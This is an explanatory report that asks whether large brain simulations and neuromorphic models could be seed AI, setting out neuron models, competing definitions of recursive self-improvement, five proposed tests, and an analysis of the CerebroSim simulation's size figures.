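# Do large brain simulations count as seed AI? How to judge a neuromorphic model as a route to general and self-improving intelligence

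## Brain simulations, brain-inspired AI and the idea of a seed AI

A brain simulation is a computer model of nerve cells and the connections between them. Neuroscientists build such models to study how brains work, and some engineers build them hoping to make machines that see, remember and reason as animals do. A seed AI, which began as a theorist's proposal, is an artificial intelligence able to understand and redesign itself, so that each improvement helps it make the next. To judge whether a brain model could start to improve itself if it were large or faithful enough, we first need to look at what these models contain.

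### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that takes in electrical signals, combines them and sends out signals of its own. Electronic Visions' *Biological background*, an introduction for users of a brain-inspired chip, divides the cell into the dendrites, a tree of branches that collects input; the soma, a central body; and the axon, a long fibre that carries the output away. The output is a spike, or action potential, a jump in voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information lies in whether and when they occur, not in their shape.

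A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another's dendrite. The University of Edinburgh's *Neurons and Spikes* explains that a spike reaching a synapse releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which changes the voltage of the receiving cell. Excitatory synapses make that cell more likely to spike, and inhibitory synapses make it less likely. Gerstner and Kistler's *Spiking Neuron Models* states that a single neuron in the vertebrate cortex often sends output to more than 10,000 others.

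Synapses also differ in strength, depending on how much transmitter the sending cell releases and how many receptors the receiving cell has. Activity can change that strength and can make or remove connections. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and it is the main way the brain learns.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Large simulations need a neuron simple enough to compute millions or billions of times over. A common choice goes back to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque, who, as Börgers, in *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*, recounts, proposed it in 1907, nearly half a century before the more detailed model of Hodgkin and Huxley. It treats the cell membrane as a leaky store of charge. In the textbook form that Neuronal Dynamics' *Integrate-And-Fire Models* gives, the voltage u obeys

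τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R I(t)

The first term on the right is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, u_rest. In the second term, I(t) is the input current and R is the membrane resistance, so input raises the voltage. The time constant τ, about 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron, sets how quickly the voltage changes. Under a separate rule, the model records a spike when u reaches a threshold and resets the voltage to a lower value.

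For example, a computer can simulate the neuron in steps of one millisecond. The voltage is 0 at rest and 1 at the firing threshold. At each step, it loses a tenth of its value to the leak and gains 0.15 from a steady input. If the neuron never fired, the voltage would settle at 1.5.

| Time (ms) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.03: spike, reset to 0 |

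The climb then starts again. The exact solution of the equation gives a spike every 10 × ln 3, or 10.99, milliseconds, which is about 91 spikes a second. With an input that would make the neuron settle at 0.9, it never fires, however long the input lasts. With twice the original input, it fires every 4.1 milliseconds, so doubling the input nearly triples the rate.

In a network, most of a neuron's input comes from other neurons, and each arriving spike raises the voltage by an amount that represents the strength of the synapse. If that amount is 0.4, three spikes that arrive together raise the voltage to 1.2, and the neuron fires. If the same spikes arrive 10 milliseconds apart, the voltage reaches only 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, because almost two-thirds of it leaks away between spikes, and the neuron does not fire. If plasticity then doubles the strength of the synapse to 0.8, the second of the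 spaced spikes brings the voltage to 1.09, and the neuron fires. Learning in this kind of model consists of changing these strengths. The equation does not include a rule for changing them, so whoever builds the simulation has to add one or leave the strengths fixed.

The model omits a good deal of biology. Daniel Eth, an applied physicist, lists examples in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017): neurons compute within their dendrites, axons and cell bodies; about 10 common neurotransmitters and about 200 less common neuromodulators act on them; they influence one another through local electric fields and diffusing chemicals; and glial cells, which don't spike, also affect transmission. How much the omissions matter depends on the purpose. Reproducing a particular person's mind may require many of these details, but someone who only wants a working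 machine may find another way to do the same job.

A second gap would remain even with more biological detail. A simulation program needs a wiring diagram and a strength for every synapse, and the neuron equation supplies neither. Yudkowsky (2002) argues in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that knowing that neurons produce human intelligence does not explain that intelligence, just as knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms does not tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them.

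### What "neuromorphic" can mean

People apply the word "neuromorphic", literally "brain-shaped", to systems with quite different aims. At least five kinds need separate names.

| Kind of system | What it takes from the brain | What its builders are after |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-scale simulation | The number of neurons or synapses, and some of the wiring | A running model as large as a brain or a large brain region |
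| Functional brain model | Model neurons, connected so as to perform chosen tasks | Particular abilities, produced in a brain-like way |
| Whole brain emulation | The detailed structure of one particular brain | The behaviour and abilities of that brain |
| Neuromorphic AI | Selected principles, with no particular brain as the original | Useful or general intelligence |
| Neuromorphic hardware | The way neurons signal, built into electronic circuits | Fast or energy-saving computation |

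IBM's 2009 "cat-scale" simulation belongs in the first row. Spaun, a model from the University of Waterloo in Canada that performs several simple tasks, belongs in the second. Brain-scale simulations are defined by their size, so a model can qualify as one without doing anything useful. A functional model can perform tasks even if it is far smaller than a brain.

Whole brain emulation requires much more than either. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online guide to part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, divides it into three steps: scanning a brain in enough detail, turning the scans into a working model, and running the model on powerful enough hardware. A poor copy might be humanlike without resembling the person scanned, or might manage some human tasks but be alien in other respects. A brain-scale simulation can skip the first two steps, since its builders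 may choose the wiring from statistics instead of copying it from an individual brain.

Unlike the rest, neuromorphic hardware is a kind of machine, not a kind of mind. A chip with neuron-like circuits can run a functional brain model, a small pattern recogniser or a random network that does nothing. An ordinary computer can run all of these too, though it may be slower or use more energy. A bigger neuromorphic chip is therefore an advance in computing capacity.

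Eth sorts the field differently, by the route that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as smart as humans in most or all respects. The three routes differ in how much they copy:

- From-scratch AGI, which Eth calls "de novo", copies nothing in particular. Programmers devise algorithms that produce intelligence, and Eth treats it largely as an extension of ordinary machine learning. It needs computing hardware and AI research.
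- Neuromorphic AGI copies certain key features of the brain's architecture. It needs hardware and neuroscience, above all a conceptual grasp of how brains process information.
- Whole brain emulation copies one person's brain. It needs knowledge of detail more than of principle, probably more hardware, and, in Eth's view, tiny probes that can record from living tissue at the scale of the parts inside a cell.

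Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2008 that emulation could work without such probes, by combining automated microscopy of preserved brain tissue with laboratory experiments on neurons. Eth doubts this because slices of dead tissue show structure but not activity. A simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, falls somewhere between the neuromorphic and emulation routes.

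This division classifies general intelligences by their origin, so a system has to be generally intelligent before it belongs to any of the three classes. A simulation with a billion neurons and no abilities is at most a step along a route. The border between the first two routes is unclear because the artificial neural networks of ordinary machine learning also began as a loose imitation of neurons, though they are not copies of the brain. Yudkowsky mocked the old boast that neural networks shared the human brain's parallel architecture. He said an earthworm's brain would have been a fairer comparison, but still wrong, given how complex real neurons are.

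### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to the seed AI

The hope of a self-improving machine was tied to brain-like circuitry from early on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1965) set out the classic argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

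Good used the argument to answer the scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with the intelligence of a man was pointless, since people can make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost, and the explosion would then repay the expense many times over.

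He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to learn from reward and punishment, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. He based this partly on the brain, which works in parallel far more than any computer of the time did. He was not certain, since a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations than a brain full of unreliable neurons. He estimated that simulating every neuron of a brain, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, would cost a hundred billion dollars, far more than he thought anyone would spend before seeing the machine work.

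Good's paper thus contains two ideas that later readers often conflated: a forecast of how engineers would build the first ultraintelligent machine, and an argument about what would follow. No step of the argument refers to neurons. Skill at designing machines drives the explosion, whatever the designer is made of, and Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would use. The argument is also conditional. It starts from a machine that already outdoes the best human designers, and it assumes that this machine and its successors can find better designs.

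A seed AI could begin small, whereas Good began with a machine already beyond human ability. Yudkowsky (1999), in the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, took credit for inventing the term and described an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could invent new technology to get past them. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) turned this idea into a forecast. He took as the default case a single seed AI that improves itself to superintelligence, and thought its rise would be extremely rapid.

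In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky added that self-improvement does not remove the need to solve the problem of building general intelligence, because a seed AI benefits from being able to change itself only once it has some intelligence to apply to the task. He also disagreed with Good about the brain, calling evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". Humans can think about their own thoughts but not about their individual neurons, and Yudkowsky wanted a design that lets the AI examine its own workings much more closely.

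### Why "artificial brains" raised the question

In 2009 journalists reported that IBM had simulated a brain on the scale of a cat's, and in 2012 they described Spaun as an "artificial brain". By then the idea of a seed AI was popular with some readers of the literature on AI risk, and some of them wondered whether a model like these could be the start of one. There was some logic to the worry, because the human brain is the one proven example of general intelligence, and a simulated brain is software that programmers can copy and edit in ways that are impossible with a biological brain. If a seed AI can start with modest abilities, a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain might be enough.

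The reasoning depends on three separate claims about a system: that it simulates a brain, that it is generally intelligent, and that it improves itself. None implies the next. A simulation can have as many neurons as a cat's cortex without behaving like a cat, and an AGI built from scratch would be generally intelligent without simulating any brain. People are generally intelligent but, as Yudkowsky observed half in jest, cannot reprogram their own neurons. Limited self-improvement does not require general intelligence. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counts programs that tune their own parameters as self-improving, but reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that "gets better at getting better".

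Each claim needs different evidence. Neuron counts and comparisons with real tissue are relevant to the first claim, and performance on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks is relevant to the second. Assessing the third requires a record of what the system changed in itself and whether those changes made it better at making further changes. The news stories of 2009 and 2012 offered evidence on the first claim and, in Spaun's case, a little on the second.

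The third claim is the easiest to grant by mistake because of plasticity. A brain model whose synapses strengthen with use does change itself, and it may well perform better afterwards. But the mailing-list message *Re: Seed AI milestones* (Yudkowsky, 2002) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that the human brain modifies itself while its low-level learning algorithms stay fixed. In the run above, plasticity raised a synapse's strength from 0.4 to 0.8, but the rule that made the change stayed the same, and a seed AI would have to be able to rewrite that rule.

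## Deciding what a system must do to count as seed AI

Writers on seed AI agree that it must be able to change more than its synapses, but they disagree about its other requirements. This matters for brain models in particular, because one definition counts a whole brain emulation as a seed AI and another excludes the same emulation, even though its behavior is the same in both cases.

### Four definitions and the verdicts they give

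Yudkowsky's 2002 definition is the strictest of the four. He reserves the term for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. This excludes systems that rewrite themselves without self-understanding, as well as systems built for another purpose, however capable they later prove to be.

Bostrom drops the condition about design. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises his definition of a seed AI as a modest AI that can bootstrap itself into an impressive one by improving its own architecture, meaning how its parts are organised rather than what it has learned. His earlier essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) used the term for a "sufficiently advanced and easily modifiable" machine intelligence that uses its intelligence to make a smarter version of itself. The two definitions differ on how capable the system must be at the start, since a modest AI may not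 be an advanced one.

*Seed AI*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a looser definition, an AGI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. When this is shortened to "an AI that rewrites its own source code", it no longer requires general intelligence or improvement. The definition also fits brain models badly, because the program that runs a simulation contains only the neuron equation and some bookkeeping. The model's abilities, if it has any, depend on wiring and synapse strengths that the program reads in as data. Changing those strengths might teach the model something even if the code stays the same. Rewriting the code might double the simulation's speed but leave the model no more intelligent.

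Barrett and Baum (2016) give the broadest definition in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They count any AI that can undergo recursive self-improvement in software or hardware as seed AI, and they list neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation as kinds of it. They include emulations because human brains can design AIs, so an emulated brain presumably could too, and it could also move to more and faster hardware. They give no such argument for neuromorphic AI, which they define, for their purposes, as seed AI that takes part of its design from the brain. Citing their list as evidence that brain-inspired systems improve themselves would therefore be circular.

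The definitions disagree in four cases. One involves an optimising compiler, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster.

| Case | Yudkowsky | Bostrom | "Rewrites its own source code" | Barrett and Baum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-sized simulation with no abilities | No | No | No | No |
| Compiler that optimises its own code | No | No | Yes | No |
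| Emulation of a skilled programmer, with access to its own files | No, since nobody designed it for this | Yes, if it can improve its architecture | Yes, if it edits its program | Yes |
| AGI built from the start to study and redesign itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody's definition admits the simulation with no abilities. The argument is over the emulation, and it turns on whether design matters.

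### Designed for self-improvement, or only capable of it

Yudkowsky insisted on design because it would let self-improvement begin at a lower level of intelligence. Builders who plan for the AI's help can use whatever intelligence it has, however little, while they are still building it. At first the AI would work on small parts of itself, with clear measures of performance that the programmers supply. He also suggested giving it a sense for code, comparable to vision, because human programmers lack one and work like painters who cannot see.

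He thought self-improvement was possible without such a design. He called it "biological chauvinism" to believe that people could build an AI equal to themselves but that this AI could never learn to improve its own code. The Alignment Forum's page on recursive self-improvement similarly says that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be able to improve itself, and that seed AIs differ in using self-improvement as their main way of becoming more intelligent. The page adds that self-improvement would be harder for some architectures, including neural networks. That counts against a brain simulation, which is a neural network, although the page gives no argument for the claim.

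The purpose of judging a brain model is to find out what it could do, and its builders' intentions are at best a clue to that. An emulation that repeatedly redesigned itself would have the same effects whether or not anyone had planned for it to do so. It therefore makes sense to keep Yudkowsky's three abilities as the standard and to treat design as evidence of how easily a system could acquire them.

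### Weak and strong self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest of the three abilities to recognise. Yudkowsky divides any process of improvement into an improver and a content base, the stock of designs or knowledge that the improver works on. Self-improvement is weak if the improver stays roughly constant while the contents build on one another, and strong if better contents make the improver itself more intelligent.

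Both of his examples of the weak kind had very large effects. He argues that human ancestors evolved faster because each adaptation for intelligence or language made further adaptations possible and increased the selection pressure for them, although the process of natural selection itself did not improve. Human culture then grew exponentially because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but human brains have hardly changed in 50,000 years.

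Accelerating progress therefore does not by itself establish strong self-improvement. A brain model that learned faster and faster might only be accumulating useful knowledge, as a child does after learning to read.

Yudkowsky knew of no natural example of strong self-improvement, and he did not claim it would be fast. A seed AI starts out weak at improving itself, so its early progress could be slower than the growth of culture, with programmers doing nearly all the work. When the AI improves one of its components, it becomes one of that component's authors, and if it later becomes more intelligent, it may be able to improve the component again. But this second improvement may be small, and it may not lead to a third.

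To describe how far a system has got, Yudkowsky set out several ladders of stages. Three of them bear directly on self-improvement.

| Stage | What the AI understands of its own code | Whether improvements run out | How the AI and the programmers divide the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It can change code without changing the underlying algorithm | It applies a fixed set of routines until it has used them up | The AI adds no more than an ordinary optimising compiler would |
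| 2 | It can change algorithms, using simple beliefs about what the code is for | It can search for more, but needs exponentially more computing for each steady gain | The AI improves a handful of components, too few to speed up the project |
| 3 | It can connect simple measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, and so invent and test new ones | It nearly always has more improvements in view, but only the programmers open up new kinds | The AI does a significant share, but the programmers' creativity drives progress |
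| 4 | It can trace the connection from intelligence as a whole down to lines of code, and add a new process that contributes to intelligence | Some of its own improvements make it smart enough to see new kinds | The AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers do it better or have more time |

The ladders are worth keeping separate because an AI can do much of the programming without opening up new kinds of improvement. An AI that can invent algorithms also may not invent better ones than its programmers had. Yudkowsky deliberately stopped before the stages at which the AI equals and then overtakes the programmers. He also left out the point at which self-improvement becomes open-ended, meaning that each round reveals enough new opportunities to sustain the next without human help.

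In 2002 he thought even the second stage of understanding was beyond existing AI. His example was recognising that two differently written versions of a simple data structure do the same job, which coding models now do routinely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its Claude models were writing over 80% of its merged code by May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck. That division of work looks most like the third stage. The share of code alone can't settle which stage this is, since programmers may write very little and still supply the ideas. A simulated network that has no information about its own program has not reached the first stage on any of the ladders.

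Every ladder requires some intelligence at the start. Yudkowsky warned that recursive self-improvement follows from having a seed AI and is "not a cheap way to achieve AI", and he expected a system without significant intelligence to stay at the first stage permanently. He allowed that general cognition might not be necessary in theory, because evolution produced general intelligence without having any. But evolution took a very long time, and he recommended building general cognition first. Anyone who hopes that a mind will emerge from a large simulated network by trial and error relies on this exception and would need to explain what selection process replaces evolution.

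### Getting better, and getting better without limit

Yampolskiy's similar taxonomy uses examples from ordinary software and adds a level, self-modification, at which software changes its code without getting better at its job. Some computer viruses do this to escape detection. According to Yampolskiy, self-improving software does get better, but the easy gains come first and the returns soon diminish. Recursively self-improving software could replace its original algorithm with a completely different one several times, with each version better than the original at producing the next.

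In 2015 he knew of no working example of the recursive kind. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply the same three levels to current AI in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They place nearly all language models and agents at the middle level and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top one. For them, the boundary depends on whether the mechanism of improvement has itself improved.

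A compiler run on its own code shows why that boundary matters. Yampolskiy supposes that the first run makes the compiler 20% more efficient and the second run 3%, and that the gains fall to zero after a few more runs. The compiler keeps its gains, but being more efficient does not give it new ways to optimise code.

He also excludes hardware that a system merely acquires. Buying more memory makes almost any program perform better without making it better at improving itself, though engineering a faster kind of memory could count. Barrett and Baum, by contrast, treat a growing supply of hardware as one way an AI might take off. Whether added hardware counts seems to depend on what the system can already do. An emulated AI researcher running on ten times the hardware could do more AI research, some of which might lead to a better design, but a simulation with no skills would not benefit in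 this way.

A definition of seed AI must also distinguish improvement from copying. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) imagines that people can build an AI equal to a human. On that assumption, the AI can also build its own equal. It does not follow that either the people or the AI can improve without limit, an ability Hall calls "universality".

His distinction exposes a gap in Barrett and Baum's case. They argue that because humans can program better AIs, an AI as smart as a human could too, and recursive self-improvement would begin. But people have so far programmed AIs that are better than earlier AIs. To start improving itself, a human-level AI has to design something better than itself, which is harder.

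Hall also separates speed from the ability to learn. He calculates that if computers kept improving at their historical rate, a human-level program would run 1,000 times faster after ten years on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second, but there might still be things it could never learn. He points out that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. A perfect simulation of a chimpanzee's brain would presumably have the same limitation at any speed, and a simulation of a cat's brain is a less promising starting point.

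A seed AI does not have to be universal in Hall's sense. If a system redesigned itself three times, getting better at redesign each time, and then got stuck, it would still have improved itself recursively up to that point.

### The five tests

These sources suggest five tests for a candidate: general competence, self-knowledge, access to its own design, retained gains and compounding gains. The list itself is this report's own. General competence comes from Yudkowsky's warning, and self-knowledge and access to the design come from his definition. The last two tests separate Yampolskiy's three levels, since self-modifying software changes itself without gaining anything, self-improving software keeps its gains, and recursively self-improving software builds on them.

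Anyone using the tests must first decide what counts as part of the system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole research operation rather than an isolated AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes it as something that AI agents, people and computing facilities can do together. This approach suits forecasts of the pace of AI research, but it is too broad for judging a brain model, because a laboratory whose staff learn from each simulation and build a better one would count as an improving system even if the simulations did none of the improving themselves. This report therefore applies the tests to the model and counts its staff's contributions separately.

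| Test | What passes | What fails | The usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| General competence | Solving unfamiliar problems in many fields, including AI design | Realistic activity with no useful behaviour, or only the tasks its builders prepared | Inferring ability from the number of neurons |
| Self-knowledge | Correctly predicting how a change to one of its parts will affect its abilities | Storing its own wiring diagram without being able to interpret it | Accepting a fluent self-description as understanding |
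| Access to its own design | Changing its learning rule, architecture or program, and running the result | Changing only synapse strengths, or depending on programmers for anything deeper | Crediting the model with changes that only its programmers can make |
| Retained gains | Keeping a change and doing better afterwards on independent measures | Improving one answer and losing the improvement when the task ends | Counting every change as an improvement |
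| Compounding gains | Producing further improvements that the earlier version could not, or producing them more easily | Repeating one method until the gains shrink away | Treating a rising performance curve as proof |

General intelligence requires many abilities that work together in one system. Neural networks can be flexible without it. Yudkowsky calls them "generically" intelligent because people can train them on any problem of a suitable kind, given enough computing power. It is uncertain how much general intelligence a seed AI needs. Yampolskiy guesses at roughly the human level but doesn't rule out less, and Barrett and Baum include a "self-improvement specialist" that is worse than people at most things but excellent at AI research. A narrow system might therefore count as seed AI if its field were AI design, but this exception wouldn't cover a model that only recognises handwritten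 digits.

Self-knowledge comes in degrees. Yudkowsky describes an imaginary AI that first notices when it is using a rule of thumb, then learns to predict the results, and finally chooses to use the rule where it helps. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fully self-improving system must be able to recover an adequate description of the relevant parts of its own structure, though not necessarily a copy of every connection.

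This test is the most open to dispute of the five, because trial and error can replace some understanding. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent described in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), changes its own code, runs experiments to check whether the changes help, and keeps an archive of variants to build on. A system that relied entirely on such experiments might still improve itself, but it would fall outside Yudkowsky's definition and would probably waste many more attempts.

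A system may also be able to change some of its layers and not others, so the claim that it "can modify itself" is too vague to be useful unless it says which layer. Chen and colleagues use "harness" for the instructions, memory, tools and code around a language model that make it into an agent. An agent can read and edit its harness fairly easily, and most of what people mean by an agent rewriting itself is this kind of editing, which may leave the underlying neural network unchanged. For a brain model, the corresponding layers are the synapse strengths, the learning rule, the architecture and the program that runs them all.

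Gains count as retained only if they outlast the task. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates local improvement, which revises behaviour within one episode, from persistent adaptation, which carries over into later ones. A language model that criticises its draft and writes a better one improves only locally. The test for seed AI must also define what counts as better. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, when any change may help in one area and harm another. If possible, the measure should also come from outside the system. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement is strongest where a formal tool such as a proof checker can verify the results, and weakest where the system assesses itself.

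On compounding, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* asks whether a retained change alters how the system produces the next improvement. Its examples include Hyperagents, a design in which one agent performs tasks and a second, editable agent improves the first. Most self-improving software can't compound its improvements because its improver is fixed, and an editable improver removes that obstacle. But an edited improver may be no better than the original, so someone would still have to compare the two on the same job.

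### Learning without redesign: a worked example

A very small network is enough to show how far learning can go without any redesign. One neuron produces a response to food. Two others detect a tone and a light, and each has a synapse onto the response neuron. Both synapses start with a strength of 0, and a signal can trigger the response on its own once its synapse reaches a strength of 0.5. The learning rule applies whenever a signal arrives together with food, and closes a fifth of the gap between the synapse's strength, w, and 1:

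new w = w + 0.2 × (1 − w)

| Times the tone has arrived with food | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the tone's synapse | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

After four pairings, the network learns to respond to the tone without the food, and it keeps that response. If a trainer then pairs the light with food, the network again needs four pairings. With a hundred more detectors, it could learn a hundred more signals, but each would still take four pairings.

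Changing the learning rule, by contrast, can speed up every future lesson. If the 0.2 becomes 0.3, the strength goes from 0 to 0.30 and then to 0.51, so each lesson takes two pairings instead of four. But the 0.2 is a number in the program, not the strength of a synapse, so experience with tones and food will never change it. A programmer could change it, but the improvement would then be the programmer's work.

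The architecture also limits what the network can learn. Suppose the trainer wants a response to the tone alone and to the light alone, but not to both together. The response neuron adds up its inputs, so if each signal is strong enough to trigger it separately, the two together will trigger it as well. No pair of connection strengths will produce the desired behaviour. An extra inhibitory neuron that fired only when both signals arrived would solve the problem, but the learning rule does not add neurons. Faster hardware would shorten the lessons, but they would need just as many pairings, and the network still could not learn this behaviour.

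The network therefore passes the test for retained gains and fails the other four. Its builders could add a second rule that raises the 0.2 whenever lessons go well. The network would then learn to learn faster, which researchers call metalearning, and for a while its gains would build on one another. This would stop when the number reached 0.5, because one pairing would then be enough and the second rule could not improve anything else. The builders would also have chosen the second rule, and the network could not replace it.

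### Could a fixed learner do AI research?

The example may seem to understate what plasticity can do. Human brains also keep the same low-level learning algorithms, yet people have learned mathematics, neuroscience and programming, and have built AI. A sufficiently powerful network with a fixed learning rule might likewise learn AI research, then use that knowledge to redesign itself.

This is correct as a claim about what is possible, and current AI provides some support for it. People choose the algorithms that train language models, yet the trained models write code for AI development. Chen and colleagues also mention FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, systems based on language models that have discovered algorithms useful for building AI. Hall's favourite argument for universality also supports the claim. Individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans, but he sees no upper bound on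 what the scientific community can learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could be the basis for an artificial version of that community. In Yudkowsky's terms, science is weak self-improvement, since the scientists' brains stay the same. If Hall is right, weak self-improvement may be able to achieve a great deal.

Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, argues that learning, combined with small optimisations to an AI's hardware, code and other levels, could lead to a mild form of superintelligence without any recursion. A system that is not a seed AI could therefore still be powerful enough to matter.

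A fixed learner may not get that far. Hall reports that in decades of attempts to build programs that keep learning, the programs eventually stalled. He also describes an argument from inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that let a learner generalise from limited experience. Strong assumptions make learning fast but narrow, and weak ones make it too slow for large problems. Hall replies that the systems that failed may all have been below some critical level of ability. According to the Alignment Forum's page, if people never modify their brains, a new discovery will eventually require more knowledge than anyone can acquire in a lifetime. A machine that doesn't age would avoid that limit, and a community can postpone it by dividing up the work.

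The five tests do not rule out a fixed learner of this kind. A system can gain access to its design by any means, so a network that learned programming and then edited its own learning rule would pass the access test, even though plasticity alone could never have changed the rule. If the network learned AI research but could not edit itself, it would be an artificial AI researcher rather than a seed AI, though it might build one.

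However, the objection depends on the words "powerful enough", and plasticity does not make a network powerful. A billion separate copies of the tone-and-light circuit would have three billion neurons and could store two billion associations, but none of them could learn to respond to either signal alone but not to both together.

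## Reading the size figures of brain-scale simulations

A billion copies of the tone-and-light circuit would have an impressive three billion neurons, nearly twice as many as IBM's cat-scale simulation of 2009. A phrase such as "human-scale brain simulation" is usually based on one or two counts of this kind, which leave out most of what someone needs to know to judge whether a simulation is seed AI. A reader can find the missing information by asking eight questions.

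| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| How many neurons are there? | This is the easiest figure to raise, since the extra neurons can be copies of the others |
| How many synapses? | Learning changes synapses, so their number limits what a network could store |
| What does each neuron compute? | A model neuron may be one equation or hundreds of linked ones |
| Where does the wiring come from? | It may come from a map of real connections, from statistics or from a random number generator |
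| Do the synapses change? | If they don't, the model cannot learn |
| How fast does it run? | At 1,000 times slower than life, one day of experience takes almost three years |
| What did the builders compare with biology? | Lifelike patterns of firing are much easier to produce than lifelike behaviour |
| Did the model run at full size? | Some published sizes are estimates |

### CerebroSim

In September 2026, a team from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *CerebroSim*). The model ran at full size on 18,432 nodes, or linked computers, of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, so both counts describe a simulation that was actually run.

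The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each of which also receives random background input. The team set it up to reproduce the activity of a brain at rest and gave it no task.

The wiring comes partly from brain scans. A magnetic resonance scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue, and the team used 18,432 of them for the cortex and 1,536 for everything else. Each voxel received neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A second type of scan, which tracks how water diffuses along nerve fibres, supplied the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to those in another. Inside a voxel, the neurons follow a template circuit. The program chooses the connections at random and draws their strengths and delays from normal distributions.

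Little of this is specific to a real brain. A table of connections among 19,968 voxels has just under 400 million entries, so there is at most one measured value for every 250,000 synapses. An average cortical voxel contains about 870,000 neurons, and the scans don't show which of them connect to each other.

Feng and colleagues left out plasticity, so the synapses never change. They thought biologists knew too little about plasticity to set its parameters reliably across a whole brain.

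To compare the model with biology, they simulated two conditions, epileptic and normal, and plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, from four voxels in the part of the cortex that handles touch. In the epileptic version, the excitatory neurons fired in irregular clusters, and the inhibitory neurons seemed to follow them less closely. The normal version was steadier. The team judged the difference consistent with epilepsy, but both plots came from the simulator, and neither is shown beside a recording from a patient. The team also acknowledged an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and the signals that brain scanners measure.

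The model's speed relative to a brain can't be worked out because Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain activity they simulated in the main computation, which took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, or about 48 minutes. The model ran about 2,900 times slower than a brain if it simulated one second of activity, or about 48 times slower if it simulated a minute. They do report that the program kept 91% of its efficiency as the machine and the model grew 128-fold together, which measures how well the program uses a supercomputer.

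Other groups do publish the simulated time. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture*, a 2026 paper on simulation software, lists it next to the size of each network. The largest network had 860 million neurons and a simulated time of 100 milliseconds. The paper also warns that two simulations built on the same wiring diagram may require quite different amounts of computation.

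### Why a network made from a random seed has learned nothing

Fixed synapses allow a large saving in memory. Programs usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed (unrelated to seed AI), and the same seed always produces the same sequence. When one of CerebroSim's neurons fires, the program can therefore recalculate the neuron's connections, use them and discard them, keeping only the rules for making them. Feng and colleagues tested this on 144 nodes, with 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index cut memory use to 65.0% of the original, and recalculating the synapses cut it to 21.8%.

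A toy example shows the drawback of this method. Suppose the seed is 3, and the program calculates the strength of neuron n's synapse by taking the last digit of 7n + 3 and dividing it by 10.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7n + 3 | 10 | 17 | 24 | 31 |
| Strength of its synapse | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If neuron 3 now learns by the rule from the tone-and-light network, a single pairing with food raises its synapse from 0.4 to 0.52. That is past the threshold of 0.5, so the network should now respond. But the program did not store the 0.52. The next time neuron 3 fires, the program calculates 7 × 3 + 3 = 24 again and uses 0.4, so the network does not respond. Changing the seed would alter the other synapses as well.

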